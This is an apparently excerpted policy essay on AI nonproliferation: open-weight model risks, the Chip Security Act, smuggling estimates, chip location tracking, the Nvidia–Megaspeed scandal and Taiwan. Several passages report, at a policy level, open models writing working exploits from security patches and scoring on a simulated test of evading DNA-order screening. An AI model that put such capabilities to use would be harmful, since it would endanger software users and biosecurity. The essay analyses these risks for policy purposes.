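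Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Removing this material is harder to reverse than refusal training because the model has less hacking knowledge to unlock, although someone with the weights can still train it on hacking material. The 2023 overview had recommended the same approach for biology. It is encouraging for Hendrycks that a Chinese company did this, but the choice was voluntary, and other developers may not follow it.

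Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could screen its customers. This obstacle is temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

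### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should plan for restrictions to fail. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, their main answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, applies the argument to nonproliferation.

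Like Horowitz and Kahn, they think AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and they add that rivals can match the most advanced models within months. To stop dangerous models from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and might eventually control what researchers publish. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls, leaving a society that had relied on them unprepared.

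They would rather put the effort into defences that work wherever an attack comes from. For biology, this means better screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. For cybersecurity, it means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and that defenders got more out of these tools than attackers did, although anyone could download them.

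Their historical evidence comes from software, where a defender can often repair a flaw once it is found. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that biology favours the attacker, since a virus can spread long before there is a vaccine or cure. It also warns that power grids and water systems can go years without software updates, and it treats frequently updated programs such as Chrome as safer. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

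DNA screening, the defence that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, may need strengthening too, because open models could help attackers get around it. Reflection found that Kimi K3 averaged 46.2 percent on a simulated test of evading screening. The test had only ten sequences, AI models graded the results, and nobody ordered any DNA, so real suppliers might catch more.

Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that nonproliferation is not a permanent defence, but say it gives policymakers time to build more durable ones. This is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. Hendrycks and Hiscott would use the time to stockpile protective equipment and prepare for outbreaks. They also want laboratories that run experiments for remote customers to screen for dangerous sequences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides want many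 of the same things, and disagree mainly about how much restriction a few months' delay would justify.

Some governments seem to be preparing for cyber capabilities to spread. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read a June warning from the cyber agencies of the US and four close allies as an admission that they could no longer confine powerful hacking AI to benign users. A few months' delay may be enough to fix well-maintained software, but it is not enough to develop and stockpile vaccines for an unknown virus, so the case for a longer delay is stronger in biology. Only a ban that China joined could provide that longer delay. An American ban alone could have stopped the release of Beam, but anyone could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored higher on virology and refused less.

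## Chip sales to China and the fight over location tracking, 2025 to 2026

When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, the CAIS Action Fund submitted recommendations that followed the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, the Fund asked for strong export controls, mandatory location verification for advanced AI chips, and the system of licences and notifications from *Superintelligence Strategy*. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested AI models, could focus on enforcing export controls.

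That last idea would have helped the short-staffed BIS at the expense of AI security, another part of the same nonproliferation programme. The Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025 and kept it testing models. But the White House's Action Plan, published in July, did call on the government to explore location verification.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

By then, the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had introduced it on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The CAIS Action Fund endorsed the bill as a remedy for large-scale chip smuggling.

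The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) examined in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software that answers location pings, periodic audits at the buyer's site, or a certificate from an American company that it still controls the chips. The department would decide which of these to accept. Companies would hold the location data themselves and notify the government if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

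Rehman, who has no legal training, makes a sensible objection to the audits. "Periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare. One who had resold chips could borrow others for the day, unless the auditors checked each chip's identity. The duty also applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a Commerce Department that wanted to go easy on the industry could settle for audits and certificates and leave out the pings, which the Fund has done most to defend.

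The act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Its supporters hoped to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to add them to the bill, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Both chambers still had to vote on a final text.

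### How many chips smugglers take to China

The Fund's main figure is that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. That is $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, a believable price for Nvidia's best products. The 140,000 figure comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and is much less certain than the Fund suggests. A month before CNAS published its study, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gave a preliminary estimate of about 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the model's assumptions. The finished study raised the central estimate to 140,000, which the Fund repeats without a range. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, also gave a very wide range, estimating that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training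 AI models.

Individual cases are better documented. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips meant for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Houston company and its owner, in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. These cases show that the trade is large, but they can't be used to calculate its total size because they include only the smuggling that investigators have found.

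Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a newer, higher estimate in *No Red Flags*. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. This figure isn't for a single year, so it doesn't contradict the CNAS estimate.

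The Fund is less careful about what the chips do in China. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites the case of a US company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million as its example of the Chinese military using American chips, but the Fund says that company supplied chip software. The case is good evidence that the Chinese military wants American technology, but location tracking would not have stopped the sale.

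Nvidia long denied that its chips were being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

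### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia publicly objected to tracking on security grounds. In the summer of 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned whether its chips were safe to use, the company said that they had no back doors (hidden access to a system), kill switches (ways to disable it remotely) or spyware, and should not have them. Hackers could exploit a back door or a kill switch. Trade groups added that the tracking technology was unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

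The Fund replied in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that a ping only measures how long a signal takes to travel. The ping would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about the models or data on it. A chip would keep working even if somebody moved it. Nvidia could add the feature in a software update, and working prototypes already existed for its H100.

The Fund has the stronger case on feasibility. Nvidia itself had described software-based location checks as technically feasible, and Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said its engineers were blunter in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that he summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm his account. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. The higher estimate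 that Transformer cites is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year.

The 50-mile (80 km) figure looks optimistic, though. To show that a chip is within that distance of a server, a reply through optical fibre has to come back within 0.8 milliseconds, including every delay in the network and the chip. The IAPS test between Tokyo and Osaka could only narrow the distance to within 933 km. Achieving 50-mile accuracy would require a server close to almost every datacentre. Usually it is enough to know that a chip is not in China, which is much easier to establish.

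The Fund also overstates the bill's protection against kill switches. It writes that the act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from construing the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A company could still install one, and another law could still require one, which matters to foreign buyers who fear kill switches.

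Another of its reassurances is that the chip's owner would control the tracking software. But the owner may be the smuggler, who can turn it off. Someone would then have to treat the missing location reports as suspicious and investigate. Since companies would hold the data, that job would fall to Nvidia or another seller, which has already been paid for the chip and may have little reason to follow up.

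The bill is much milder than the March 2025 plan, which proposed self-disabling chips. The Fund now presents the absence of geofencing as one of the bill's merits. That was probably wise politically. But under the bill, the US would learn that a chip had reached China only when it was too late to get it back. The information would mostly help the US punish the reseller and stop the next shipment.

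Without the features the Fund gave up, the measure suits a policy aimed at China better than one aimed at rogue actors. China needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so catching resellers after their first few shipments could still deny it a lot of compute. A terrorist group may need only one small shipment, so those features were the important ones for stopping it.

The Fund's arguments have moved in the same direction. Its 2025 submission named rogue actors as those who must not get chips. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* is mostly about China's military, China's surveillance of the Uyghurs, and the AI race, which the Fund says America leads because it has more and better chips. It mentions Iran in one line and makes no argument about terrorists. The contrast with *Superintelligence Strategy* is only partial. That paper also says that letting companies sell chips to anyone who can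 pay, including adversaries, is neither credible nor coherent, and it predicts that countries with more chips could outcompete the rest. But these are the views of three authors and an advocacy group. When Hendrycks himself announced the paper, he said only that keeping compute from powerful states was worth considering.

### From the H20 ban to the Nvidia hearing

While the Fund was lobbying for tracking, the Trump administration kept changing which chips China could legally buy. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls, then reversed the decision in July. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Houston case, President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS put this into a rule, which replaced the presumption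 of refusal for such chips with case-by-case licensing and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the US.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment had told Transformer that location verification made sense only if the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. After the H200 decision he looked right, because location tracking can't keep China from getting chips that are sold to it under licence.

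A scandal at Nvidia reversed the trend. It centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and on Jensen Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation on 12 November 2026. Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that he was back in the job by the end of the month. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony for the Senate hearing, he said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He added that he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

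In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire lists the warning signs about Megaspeed. In November 2023, three weeks after the US barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire writes that after two days of hearings, nobody had established how many chips went to China.

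A registry with pings would have helped to answer that question. If Megaspeed moved chips from Southeast Asia to China, their pings would have stopped coming from their registered locations. But Megaspeed's main customer was the Chinese company Alibaba, and a Chinese company can use a chip without moving it. Scott complained in his opening statement, printed in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Those chips would all pass a location check. The remedy for remote use is to screen cloud companies' customers, as Hendrycks proposed in 2023.

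The case also weakens one of the Fund's selling points, that companies rather than the government would do the checking. McGuire thinks the hearings showed a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and the danger of leaving enforcement to private firms.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that Dille, in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026), called the first policy response to the scandal. It stopped Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they were not allowed to buy, and required licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Fund had warned that a government unable to track chips must either tolerate smuggling or restrict whole regions and push honest buyers there towards Chinese suppliers. The new rule is decent evidence for that argument, and tracking could give Washington a reason to relax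 it.

Nvidia gave up much of its resistance. On 30 November it said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its own monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia was under great pressure, but it had evidently decided that it could track its chips without losing too many customers.

### Would cutting China off backfire?

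Two other bills may join the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines. Together they would commit the US much more firmly to denying China compute, a policy Hendrycks had expressed doubts about in 2024.

The usual objection is that China will learn to make its own chips if it can't buy American ones. The Fund answers that China is a long way from doing so. It puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand for 1.8 million H20s, and notes that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. But these figures are for 2025, and the objection is about how fast the gap will close. Transformer mentions reported Chinese plans to triple AI chip production in a year. Tripling 200,000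 would give 600,000, still only a third of the demand for H20s, but a few more years of growth at anything like that rate could close the gap.

A better reply is that selling chips to China doesn't stop it from building its own. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Beijing urged Chinese companies to avoid them. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s as well, according to Faisal. A government so determined to be self-sufficient will protect its chipmakers from foreign competition whether or not the US blocks sales. The controls probably still speed up China's chip development, because Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips will use worse domestic ones and help their makers improve. The MATCH Act is meant to slow that development by denying Chinese chipmakers the machines they need. It depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sell many of those machines.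 *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the package in July.

If the self-sufficiency objection is right, the US loses its lead sooner. Robert Wright, a journalist who interviewed Hendrycks on the day the paper appeared, writes in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* that the American restrictions, which all three authors support, make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. When China could buy the best chips from TSMC's Taiwanese factories, it had a reason not to start a war that might destroy them, and the controls have removed much of that reason.

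This part of his argument is true but incomplete, because China's decision about Taiwan will depend mainly on politics and its chances of military success. TSMC also makes many less advanced chips that Chinese industry still needs, so the deterrent has not disappeared.

Wright's other argument is harder to dismiss because it rests on the paper's own logic. Under MAIM, China would sabotage an American project that came close to superintelligence, and such projects depend on chips from Taiwan. If the US pulls far enough ahead, destroying the chip factories becomes a goal in itself for China, when before it would have been a drawback of invading. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss attacks on datacentres, but by their reasoning a chip factory is also a target, though an imperfect one because the US would keep the chips it already had. Still, total computing power is growing so fast that a country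 that stopped receiving new chips would lose a large part of its expected advantage within a year or two.

He adds that MAIM can keep the peace only if each side knows what the other finds threatening. He suspects that China sees the chip controls as a much more serious threat than American officials realise. If so, the United States could come close to provoking an attack while believing it was only enforcing trade law.

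To address the Taiwan risk, the paper proposes manufacturing high-end AI chips in the US. Hendrycks had liked this idea since 2024, and the Fund included it in its submission. Domestic manufacturing would limit the damage to the US from a war. It would also weaken the motive Wright derives from MAIM for attacking Taiwan's chip factories, because China would gain little by destroying factories the US no longer needed.

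Moving chip production to the US carries risks during the transition. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in October 2025, but it still relied then on plants in Taiwan for the advanced packaging that turns such wafers into finished AI chips. As American production grows, China would have a reason to strike Taiwan early, while doing so could still cripple American AI. The US would also have less of an economic stake in defending the island. Factories in Arizona would not restore China's own stake in TSMC. Only selling China chips could do that, and Beijing's response to the H20 suggests it may no longer want to depend on them.
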